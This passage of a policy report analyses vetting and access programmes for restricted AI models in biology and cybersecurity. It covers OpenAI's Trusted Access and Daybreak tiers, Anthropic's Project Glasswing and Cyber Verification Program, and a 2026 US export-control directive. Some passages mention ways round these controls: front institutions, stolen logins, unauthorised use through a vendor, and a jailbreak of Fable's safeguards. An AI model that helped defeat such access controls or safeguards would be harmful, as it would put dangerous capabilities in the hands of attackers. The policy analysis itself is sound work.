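| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Audit logs, detection of unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's intent |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or evade diagnosis | Accreditation of identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, detection of unusual behaviour across institutions |
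| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the use | A secure research environment, decoy data, recognition of users by how they type and move the cursor |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, records of the data's origin, joint detection of misuse without pooling raw data |

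In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. If they trained a model there on very hazardous data, the environment would also bar them from exporting the weights. The laboratory could still analyze the data, but it couldn't post the model online.

Some evidence suggests that controlling data limits what models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left out viral data and found that the models did worse on virus-related tasks. Some members of Bloomfield's group then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting sequences it hadn't seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This suggests that the missing data mattered and that someone with the weights and the data can partly undo the omission.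 Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, restricting experimental measurements will help less than they assume in their levels.

Under this scheme, the influenza laboratory would produce restricted data as well as use a restricted model. Its measurements of which mutations evade antibodies seem to fit BDL-3, or BDL-4 where a variant evades antibodies better than known strains do. The head of the laboratory would classify the data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, which Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create, would write the rules and review some of the most worrying experiments itself. The university would take part in these decisions but would not always make the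 final one.

### What OpenAI asks of biology institutions

OpenAI offers several kinds of special access for biology. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers its ordinary models, and GPT-Rosalind has its own application process. OpenAI also offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, which gives more detailed answers in sensitive areas but still blocks output associated with weapons. Only institutions that already have a service agreement with the company can apply for this version, regardless of how good their biosafety is. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety controls, security controls and the intended use among the factors the company considers.

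To join Trusted Access for Biology Research, an applicant needs a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation or the proposed users, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for further documents before approval and at any time afterwards. The mission requirement probably screens companies better than universities, because almost any research fits a university's mission, while a logistics firm that wanted to study viral mutations would stand out.

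The university warrants that the answers are "true and correct in all respects", but the signer declares them accurate only to the best of their knowledge. An honest mistake about the university's security could therefore put the university in breach even though the signer's declaration was truthful. The university must also tell OpenAI when an answer goes out of date.

OpenAI's terms make the duty to supervise fairly concrete. They refer to misconduct policies with reporting channels, and to basic controls against insiders, such as periodic access reviews and background checks where appropriate. They also call for a named person to monitor insider threats and oversee use of the programme. The 24-hour deadline for reporting misuse also applies to any violation of the terms and to suspected unauthorised access.

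The wording of the indemnity does not limit it to cases where the university was careless. It could plausibly apply even when a thief uses a scientist's login, although a court might read it more narrowly.

Giving false information, or failing to correct outdated information, is a material breach of both the biology terms and the university's wider agreement with OpenAI. A careless answer about one laboratory could therefore put other departments' use of OpenAI's services at risk. Even without a breach, OpenAI can suspend or end access, with no refund, whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. It can also demand new assurances or impose new conditions, and the biology terms include no appeal procedure.

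OpenAI relies even more on the institution for GPT-Rosalind. According to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats controlled access as the main safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses automatic monitors to block unsafe output from its flagship models in real time, but does not use them for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Instead, it reviews signs of misuse after granting access and can narrow or revoke that access.

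Customers must limit the model to people with a legitimate need, give each person only the access their work requires, and end access for anyone who no longer needs it. OpenAI tries to watch for misuse, for customers that let these controls lapse, and for material changes in a customer's group of users.

OpenAI now offers two levels of access to GPT-Rosalind, called Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to get Research, which is for frontier biology.

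If a university has an enterprise agreement, a member with authority to represent it can apply, and a verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and activate access. At a US university without such an agreement, the head of a laboratory can apply for it through the Rosalind Academic Plan and then manages who has access. The laboratory head knows the ten people far better than a central office does, but also has more to gain if they get access to the model.

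Rosalind Biodefense, the programme of free API use for defensive projects, has its own application process. OpenAI's form has sections on responsible use, security and team readiness, and the company gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. A separate track serves selected US government and allied partners, whose public health or biodefence missions OpenAI must approve. R&D World reports that one early user, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is combining GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputing to design and evaluate medical countermeasures.

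### The influenza laboratory under both schemes

Under both *Know Your Scientist* and Trusted Access for Biology Research, the university would first confirm who the people in the ten-person laboratory are and what they want to do. The duties under the two schemes differ much more once access begins.

| | Feldman and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The university, for its researchers | Someone with authority to act for the organisation |
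| What the university attests | Identity, post and legitimate purpose | The truth of every answer on the form |
| What it must do afterwards | Keep researchers under suitable oversight, including any outsiders it sponsors | Monitor access, correct outdated answers, report problems within 24 hours |
| What access it can lose | Access for the whole institution, possibly with several providers | Its access to the programme, without a refund |
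| What it can be made to pay | Nothing under the proposal | Third-party claims against OpenAI from use that breaks the terms |

Suppose the technician notices that the visiting scholar's account was active overnight, while the scholar was on a long flight. Under OpenAI's terms, the university would have to report its suspicion within 24 hours, before it knew what had happened. Under the proposal by Feldman and colleagues, it could investigate for weeks without telling anyone, unless the provider noticed the unusual activity first. A short deadline gives the provider a chance to suspend the account in time, but some reports will be false alarms, such as a script the scholar had left running.

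If the laboratory legitimately moved from influenza to coronaviruses, OpenAI's terms would require the university to report the change, since its application would no longer be accurate. Feldman and colleagues do not require this, although their monitoring depends on the declared purpose. The provider might therefore flag the laboratory's new queries as suspicious only because nobody had updated its file.

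*Know Your Scientist* accommodates the visiting scholar more easily, because the university can sponsor him. Trusted Access for Biology Research has no separate procedure for sponsoring outsiders. OpenAI allows authorised personnel to use GPT-Rosalind for internal work, and the university would have to ask whether that includes someone employed by another institution.

### How well institutions know their scientists

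Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review, so one more request for access should add little work. This is persuasive about the scientist's workload but less so about the university's. A biosafety committee knows how to judge whether a laboratory can handle a virus safely, but judging whether someone's queries to a model suggest bad intentions takes a different skill. A project done entirely on a computer might also never come before the committee.

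Experience with research oversight gives further reason for doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the US government has at times asked non-experts to apply vague standards, and that ethics committees regularly judge studies far outside their members' expertise. The NIH guidelines at the centre of US biosafety policy apply only to institutions that take NIH grants, so a private company could have a serious research programme without the biosafety committee that a provider might look for. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules precise enough to leave little room for local judgement, whereas Feldman and colleagues deliberately let each provider set its own criteria for trusting an institution.

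Institutions also have a conflict of interest, because they benefit from the research they oversee. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that self-regulation protects academic freedom, but they think it gives too much authority to people who aren't objective enough about the risks. They think self-regulation at every stage is probably inappropriate for pathogen data used in AI. Their argument is about data, but it applies at least as strongly when a university nominates its own star virologist for access to a restricted model.

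Feldman and colleagues' partial answer is the provider's own monitoring. This would help if the virologist's queries looked strange, but much less if they looked like ordinary virology and the only warning signs were in the laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues also keep the institution involved by having its committee do the first review, but they add an outside board and a right of appeal.

Staff turnover is a more ordinary problem. If a university has 1,000 approved users who stay for four years on average, about 250 will leave each year. If the personnel office takes a month to tell whoever manages the accounts, roughly 20 former employees will still have access at any moment. OpenAI's requirement to remove people who no longer need GPT-Rosalind addresses this problem, but the one-time request that Feldman and colleagues describe does not.

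Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious downloads a week before a user leaves. The provider would need the leaving date, which only the university has. An automatic expiry date on each account, as in the RUSI scheme, would give the provider this date for visitors, who usually know from the start when they will leave.

Feldman and colleagues concede that a malicious scientist with a genuine post could do legitimate work while slowly testing a model's limits, and that monitoring may miss this. They also concede that a state could set up a front institution, which would defeat the first tier completely by vouching for its own agents. They reply that their scheme mainly deters lone actors, and that banks have found ways to detect well-resourced criminals behind complicated ownership. The second reply is weaker, because a bank can look for money moving between related companies,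 while a front laboratory might publish ordinary papers and leave no comparable trail.

They are less sympathetic to people without an institution. They think someone who has no affiliation and doesn't do cutting-edge biology has little reason to use tools that could design pandemic agents, just as nobody should work unsupervised with live ones. They also argue that a design usually needs laboratory testing before it has any practical effect, so the designer will need an institution or a collaborator anyway. This argument is strong when the model designs whole genomes, but weaker when the user wants to test a model's accuracy or write software for it, because that work may never need a laboratory.

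Carter and Butchello take the problem of exclusion more seriously. Several of their interviewees warned that measures of legitimacy put newer and poorer institutions at a disadvantage, particularly in the Global South. Their framework therefore accepts membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation, in place of a conventional affiliation. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to make these decisions. Another pointed out that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear their research interests will attract intimidation or funding cuts. A sponsor doesn't solve that problem, especially if the scientist fears the institution or the government that funds it.

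### Trials and results so far

Feldman and colleagues report no trial of *Know Your Scientist*. Carter and Butchello based their framework on six case-study interviews, further interviews with 15 people, and a workshop in September 2025. The case studies describe real arrangements but don't measure how well they stop misuse. One small foundation had mostly shared its datasets with people it already knew, so it had never needed a formal way to verify strangers. Another organisation was still considering a tiered system and expected staff time and legal fees to be a serious burden. The experiments behind the Biosecurity Data Levels test whether data affects a model's abilities, not whether the proposed controls would keep that data from a determined thief.

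OpenAI's programmes are in use, but the OpenAI system card has no figures to show how accurately the company chooses its customers. It doesn't report how many applicants OpenAI refused, how many it should have refused, or how often an approved organisation broke the rules. The card does give detailed scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. For instance, the model got 53.31% of questions about correcting faults in laboratory procedures right, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5.

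Health research offers working examples of institutional vouching. The All of Us Research Program's *Data Access Framework*, which covers a large US collection of health data, requires an institution to sign a data use agreement before any of its researchers can become authorised users. Each researcher must then prove their identity to NIST's IAL2 standard. FaceBase, a repository of data on the development of the face and skull, requires a signatory who can legally bind the institution. It counts staff and trainees under the lead scientist's direct supervision as approved users, for a limited period and only for the approved purpose. All ten members of the influenza laboratory would have to prove their identity under the All of Us rules, while FaceBase's rules would rely more on the laboratory head's supervision.

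These arrangements show that institutions will sign such agreements and that researchers will put up with the checks. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they exist mainly to protect people's privacy, and a scientist who misuses health records poses a different danger from one who designs a virus. They also give some idea of the burden on researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists have complained that decisions seem arbitrary and are difficult or impossible to appeal.

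A provider could test a sponsorship scheme without waiting for a disaster. With a university's agreement, it could submit applications from invented researchers and count how many the university endorses. It could also measure how long honest applicants wait and how long former employees keep their access.

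## Access programmes run by AI companies

In cybersecurity, the sponsor is usually an employer. OpenAI and Anthropic each approve a company or public body, which then decides which of its staff may use the less guarded models. *Know Your Scientist* would require a university to tell the provider which scientists it is nominating. Employers mostly don't have to name the staff they choose, so the provider depends even more on the employer's judgement.

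### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI used automatic monitoring to detect suspicious requests and expected this to sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, so it offered trusted access to people whose work was affected. Anyone who needed an even more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme.

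In April OpenAI added further tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals could verify their identity, and enterprises could request access for a whole team. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, including large banks and security vendors. It stated the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

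OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three levels of access in place by June. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with safeguards better suited to their work. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised tasks such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its suite of security products.

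| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No approval needed | General models with ordinary safeguards | Reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a reported flaw is real |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on newer general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw |

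A Red organisation needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies its security setup before granting access. Some safeguards remain even for Red organisations.

Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security requirements or lose access. Users can no longer share access by giving someone a password alone, but they can still hand over the key. Individuals can't apply for Red, although a few have been given access as an exception.

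### How an employer's approval covers its staff

If a penetration-testing firm with 40 employees applies to OpenAI for access, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. The person who signs confirms that they have authority to act for the firm and have obtained every internal approval. OpenAI then checks that person's identity document and some basic facts about the business. Its guidance describes no similar check on the other 39 employees.

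After OpenAI approves a firm, the extra capabilities stay off by default. The owner of the firm's workspace turns them on for chosen people or groups, and the owner of its API account does the same for chosen projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, each user must then switch Daybreak on before making a request. This arrangement is sensible because the firm knows which of its staff do security work. The terms limit access to personnel with "a valid need", but let the firm decide who has one.

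An employee's access also depends on the firm's standing. Someone enabled only for Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if the firm has Red approval, and the ordinary safeguards if it doesn't. OpenAI knows the same amount about the employee in both cases, so it is relying on what it knows about the firm.

The firm judges whether employees are trustworthy when it hires them, and whether they need the model when it turns on their access. OpenAI doesn't see either judgement directly. A firm that hires carefully but manages access carelessly could still give a powerful model to someone who left the security team a year ago.

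### Project Glasswing and access to Mythos

Anthropic at first chose its partners itself. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations a preview of its unreleased model Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it chose the partners because they are responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. They were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

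In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were all chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it doesn't explain how it reached that number. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

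This selection criterion measures how much the partner has to protect. It is a good reason to help an electricity company, but Anthropic can't use it to judge whether the company's staff are honest or its accounts are secure. Anthropic has to rely on the company's own hiring for honest staff and on the security requirements for secure accounts.

Anthropic worked with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before this expansion. The government's role grew in June, when an export control directive suspended access to Mythos 5, the next version.

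By October, organisations could themselves apply for access to Mythos models. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less restricted models for approved security professionals. It extended the programme to Mythos and divided it into three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit |
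| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has stricter requirements for higher tiers of access. For Defense Access, an organisation describes its work, verifies its business and attests to basic login security. For Red Team Access, it must also attest that it controls the devices its staff use and carries out background checks. These checks are one of the few requirements in either company's programme that concern the character of individual employees, but the organisation conducts them itself and Anthropic relies on its attestation.

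The applicant must then show that it does this kind of work. A testing firm can cite a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a recent test report, contract extract or client reference. This evidence is harder to fake than a stated purpose, though it shows competence more than good intentions.

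Which users in an approved organisation get access depends partly on its subscription. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role, while on the smaller Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user. If the 40-person firm had a Team plan, its bookkeeper would get the same relaxed safeguards as its malware analyst.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Project Glasswing's members move into this tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic has worked with them for months, which is some reason to treat them differently. But the exemption also preserves the advantage of the organisations Anthropic hand-picked in spring over equally capable ones that apply later.

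The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons an organisation may be refused access: its main business is not defensive, Anthropic cannot verify it, or it does not meet the tier's requirements. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. Even an honest applicant can do little about this risk, which depends on its country's laws, although it can fix problems such as weak login security. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

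### The case for giving defenders access first

Supporters of *differential access*, the strategy behind these programmes, argue that refusing everyone access to a capability doesn't keep it from attackers for long. Attackers can use openly available models that are slightly behind the best ones, or steal a restricted model, and a state may be able to build its own. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, a blanket refusal mainly keeps the capability from people who follow the rules. Giving defenders early access lets them find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

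Under this strategy, a developer would promote weaker tools widely, give more dangerous ones to vetted defenders, and keep the most dangerous for a select few. It would choose defenders based on how much other people depend on them and whether they can use the tool safely. These criteria often conflict. A small hospital may have patients' lives at stake but only one overworked person in charge of its computers. A large security vendor, with hundreds of specialists and well-protected systems, will find it much easier to qualify. The vendor's access may still help the hospital, but only if the hospital can afford the vendor's protection.

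Project Glasswing offers some evidence that a head start is useful. By Anthropic's own count, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. We can't tell from this count how many of those flaws an attacker would have found. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic identifies checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

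The benefit of early access therefore depends on whether defenders repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose attackers get one nine months after defenders do. A flaw that defenders find in the second month and repair in the sixth is closed in time. If the repair takes until the twelfth month, attackers have three months to find and use the flaw. Approving more organisations to search for flaws would do little to shorten that delay unless some of them also had the staff to repair what they found.

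### Two companies as gatekeepers

The main worry about these programmes is their effect on competition. If the best security work requires a restricted model, the companies that control it decide who can do that work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry, and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI restrict dangerous capabilities while making money from them.

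The early lists of participants partly support this objection. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were on both Anthropic's list of launch partners and the list OpenAI published nine days later. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so a smaller rival outside both programmes had to compete with firms that could use two restricted models.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, and has run on Mythos 5 since August. OpenAI's Daybreak suite does similar work. A start-up that wants to sell a code scanner may therefore need approval from a competitor. An applicant who is refused without explanation can't rule out a commercial motive, though none of this shows that either company has refused anyone for that reason.

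Both companies reply, in effect, that they intend to give many more people access. OpenAI says that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it aims to make capabilities like those of Mythos generally available once it has strong enough safeguards. The opening of applications in October was a concrete step towards wider access. This partly answers the complaint that too few firms benefit, but the two companies still decide which firms do.

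Precise public criteria would help more with that part of the objection, because a rejected firm could see what it lacked. Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access are fairly precise, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. A firm founded six months ago can't use the route for smaller firms, but it can still qualify with a recent public credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known vendor can show easily but a new firm with two excellent testers may struggle to show before it has the model.

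The rivalry between the two companies also limits their power somewhat, since a firm that one of them refuses can apply to the other. If Anthropic was right about how quickly other developers would catch up, firms will have more alternatives, but a refused firm could lose its customers in the meantime.

### What happens after approval

OpenAI sets out organisations' main duties in an addendum to its ordinary service agreement. Anthropic's public guide to its programme is less of a legal document. Participants also accept separate terms, which may contain duties the guide leaves out.

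| | OpenAI's addendum | Anthropic's programme guide |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | No clause | Anthropic retains data for monitoring, with some exemptions |
| Onward access | The customer's own personnel only, unless OpenAI agrees in writing | Internal use only, with separate approval for each service to customers |
| Reporting misuse | Immediately, on reasonable suspicion | No deadline |
| Suspension | Whenever OpenAI considers it necessary | At Anthropic's discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies |
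| Appeal | No clause | No procedure; refused applicants can reapply after seven days |
| Paying for harm | Indemnity, without the usual limits on liability | No clause |

Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default period of 30 days for Mythos models. By default, people must also be able to review what the automatic monitors flag. Thirty days is enough to investigate a sudden burst of strange requests, but perhaps too short to notice a tester whose work gradually moves towards systems they have no permission to attack. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible customers store the data themselves and would check it automatically.

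OpenAI also monitors use, but its addendum doesn't require customers to keep their own records. The security firm has to report its suspicions to OpenAI at once, but the addendum doesn't require OpenAI to tell a customer what its monitors find. The same gap weakened the university's supervision of its laboratory.

The cyber terms set a stricter reporting duty than OpenAI's biology terms, which allow 24 hours. They require firms to report unauthorised use, and any use outside the approved purpose, "immediately", so a firm that delays its report until its investigator returns from leave has probably breached them.

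The customer also takes responsibility for everything done with its approved credentials, and gives OpenAI the same kind of indemnity as under the biology terms. Service contracts often cap a customer's liability, but the addendum removes any caps in the main agreement. In principle, a stolen key could leave the 40-person firm owing more than the firm is worth. Beyond that point, a larger potential bill gives the firm no further reason to be careful, and OpenAI couldn't collect the excess.

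OpenAI can suspend a customer on the same broad grounds as in biology, and the addendum doesn't promise notice, reasons or an appeal. Immediate suspension is easy to defend, because someone with a stolen login can do a lot of damage in a few hours. The lack of an appeal is harder to justify, because OpenAI could review the decision without added risk while the account stayed suspended.

Anthropic's seven-day rule lets refused applicants try again quickly, which is useful if the first application only lacked a document. It helps less when Anthropic has withdrawn an organisation's access over suspected misuse, because the organisation can't answer a suspicion nobody has explained. It also helps dishonest applicants who keep trying, unless Anthropic recognises them from earlier attempts.

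### Customers and contractors

OpenAI lets a customer test systems that belong to someone else if the owner has given explicit permission. This matters to penetration-testing firms, which work for other people, because a rule limiting access to internal use could make the model nearly useless to them. Ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't allow the customer to pass the model on or build it into a product.

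OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security vendors. In June, it allowed participating vendors to use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell to customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that partners' products and services would also get its frontier cyber models (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Under these arrangements, vendors provide the models' capabilities to people OpenAI has never assessed.

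Anthropic tries to reduce the need to assess people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do that.

The programme's rules for outside customers follow this reasoning. In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and send the hospital a report they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't instruct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Every service or product needs its own approval, and a named officer of the company must sign off on it.

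With a managed service, nobody has to vouch for the hospital's employees as users of Mythos, but somebody still has to confirm that the hospital owns or operates the system being tested. Otherwise, a criminal could pose as the hospital, order the test and receive a list of weaknesses in its network. The testing firm is better placed than Anthropic to confirm this, because it signs the contract and talks to the people who run the system.

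The rules are harder to apply to freelancers. OpenAI's addendum allows access for a customer's "own personnel" but doesn't define the phrase, so the firm would have to ask whether its six freelance testers count. OpenAI's extra terms for government users are clearer. They allow contractors to use the access, but only to support the approved government work. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. This works for a hospital that hires the firm, but badly for a freelancer, who can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual.

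In April 2026, people without authorisation reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. Approving an organisation does not vet its contractors.

### When a sponsor loses its standing

If OpenAI withdrew its approval of the security firm, every employee whose access depended on that approval would lose the extra capabilities. They could still use the general models with ordinary safeguards, unless OpenAI had also closed their accounts. Whether all of them should lose the extra capabilities depends on why the firm lost its approval.

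If the firm faked its background checks, OpenAI or Anthropic should suspend everyone the firm vouched for at once, because it relied on those checks for all of them. It should restore people only after assessing them some other way. The same applies if the firm has lost control of its accounts and can't tell who is using them.

Suppose instead that one tester used the model on a system he had no permission to attack, and the firm reported him within the hour. The provider should remove him and ask which manager approved his access. It might recheck the other people that manager approved, but it has learnt little about the remaining staff. If it cut off all 40 employees, the next firm to discover a dishonest tester would have a strong reason not to report him.

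A firm can also lose its standing through no wrongdoing, for example by closing or being taken over by a company whose customers are mainly military. Its employees should then have time to find another sponsor or to apply as individuals for the lower tier. When a tester's employer closes, his proof of identity and certificates are still valid, but the employer's statement that he needs the model for his job is no longer true. A provider that stored these facts separately could ask him only for a new sponsor, without repeating the identity check, and it shouldn't record his lost access as misconduct.

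The provider can treat people differently only if it knows who received access through whom. Anthropic counts the users in its two higher tiers, and OpenAI lets administrators turn on access for particular people. Neither arrangement necessarily records why the firm chose someone or which manager approved it. The firm would have to keep that record, and the record would have to remain available if the firm were suspended.

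Anthropic already withdraws access collectively in one minor case. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the seat limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, every workspace loses access until the organisation is back within the limit. With 75 people approved for Red Team Access, adding one more would lock out all 76. That is tolerable for a mistake an administrator can correct in a few minutes, but it would be a poor way to handle misconduct, which may take weeks to correct.

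The firm's customers may suffer most if Anthropic suddenly withdraws its approval. A hospital could lose the firm's managed service in the middle of an attack, and it may never have known that the service depended on Anthropic's approval. Anthropic asks the firm how the service runs and what customers receive, but its guide doesn't call for a list of customers, so Anthropic might not know whom to warn. Anthropic could require the firm to name a replacement for emergencies, or let a supervised team finish work already under way. If the people running the service were themselves under suspicion, neither option would be safe, and the hospital would need another approved defender within hours.

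## Government approval of who may use a restricted model

Anthropic and OpenAI originally decided for themselves which organisations to admit to Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in who may use some of the most capable models, and has influenced whether companies could release those models at all. Approving a model means judging what it can do and how well its safeguards work, and the result applies to everyone, whereas approving users means judging particular organisations. In June, officials often made both decisions at once, so it isn't always clear whether they had judged the model or the organisations.

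### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary review of new models and covers the models in much more detail than their users.

Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A participating developer gives the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

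Under one clause, the developer would "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select those partners, so that early access promotes secure innovation and strengthens the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The clause doesn't establish who proposes names, which official approves them or what an organisation must show to qualify.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models and creates no rights enforceable against the government. An organisation that officials left out therefore couldn't rely on it to challenge them. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have gone further, because the order invokes no statute that would support compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

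The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. By then, the government had intervened in the release of three models or model families.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an order covering Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

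The legal basis was export control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) classes the directive as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) identifies the authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export rules can apply within the United States because they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic could apply for individual licences and faced criminal and civil penalties if it gave access without one.

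Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law, because it restricts the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the regulations have to be stretched to cover it. Someone with an account has potential access to answers the model hasn't produced yet, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access is not a release of technology. The department might have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

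Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and accounts of the government's motive differ. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the alarm and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports a different concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

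These concerns need different remedies. A jailbreak is a fault in the model that an American criminal can exploit as easily as a foreign criminal can, so barring every foreign national did little to address it. The ban also went much further than necessary to deal with a user with ties to China, because the government could have had Anthropic remove that user.

### More than 100 approved organisations

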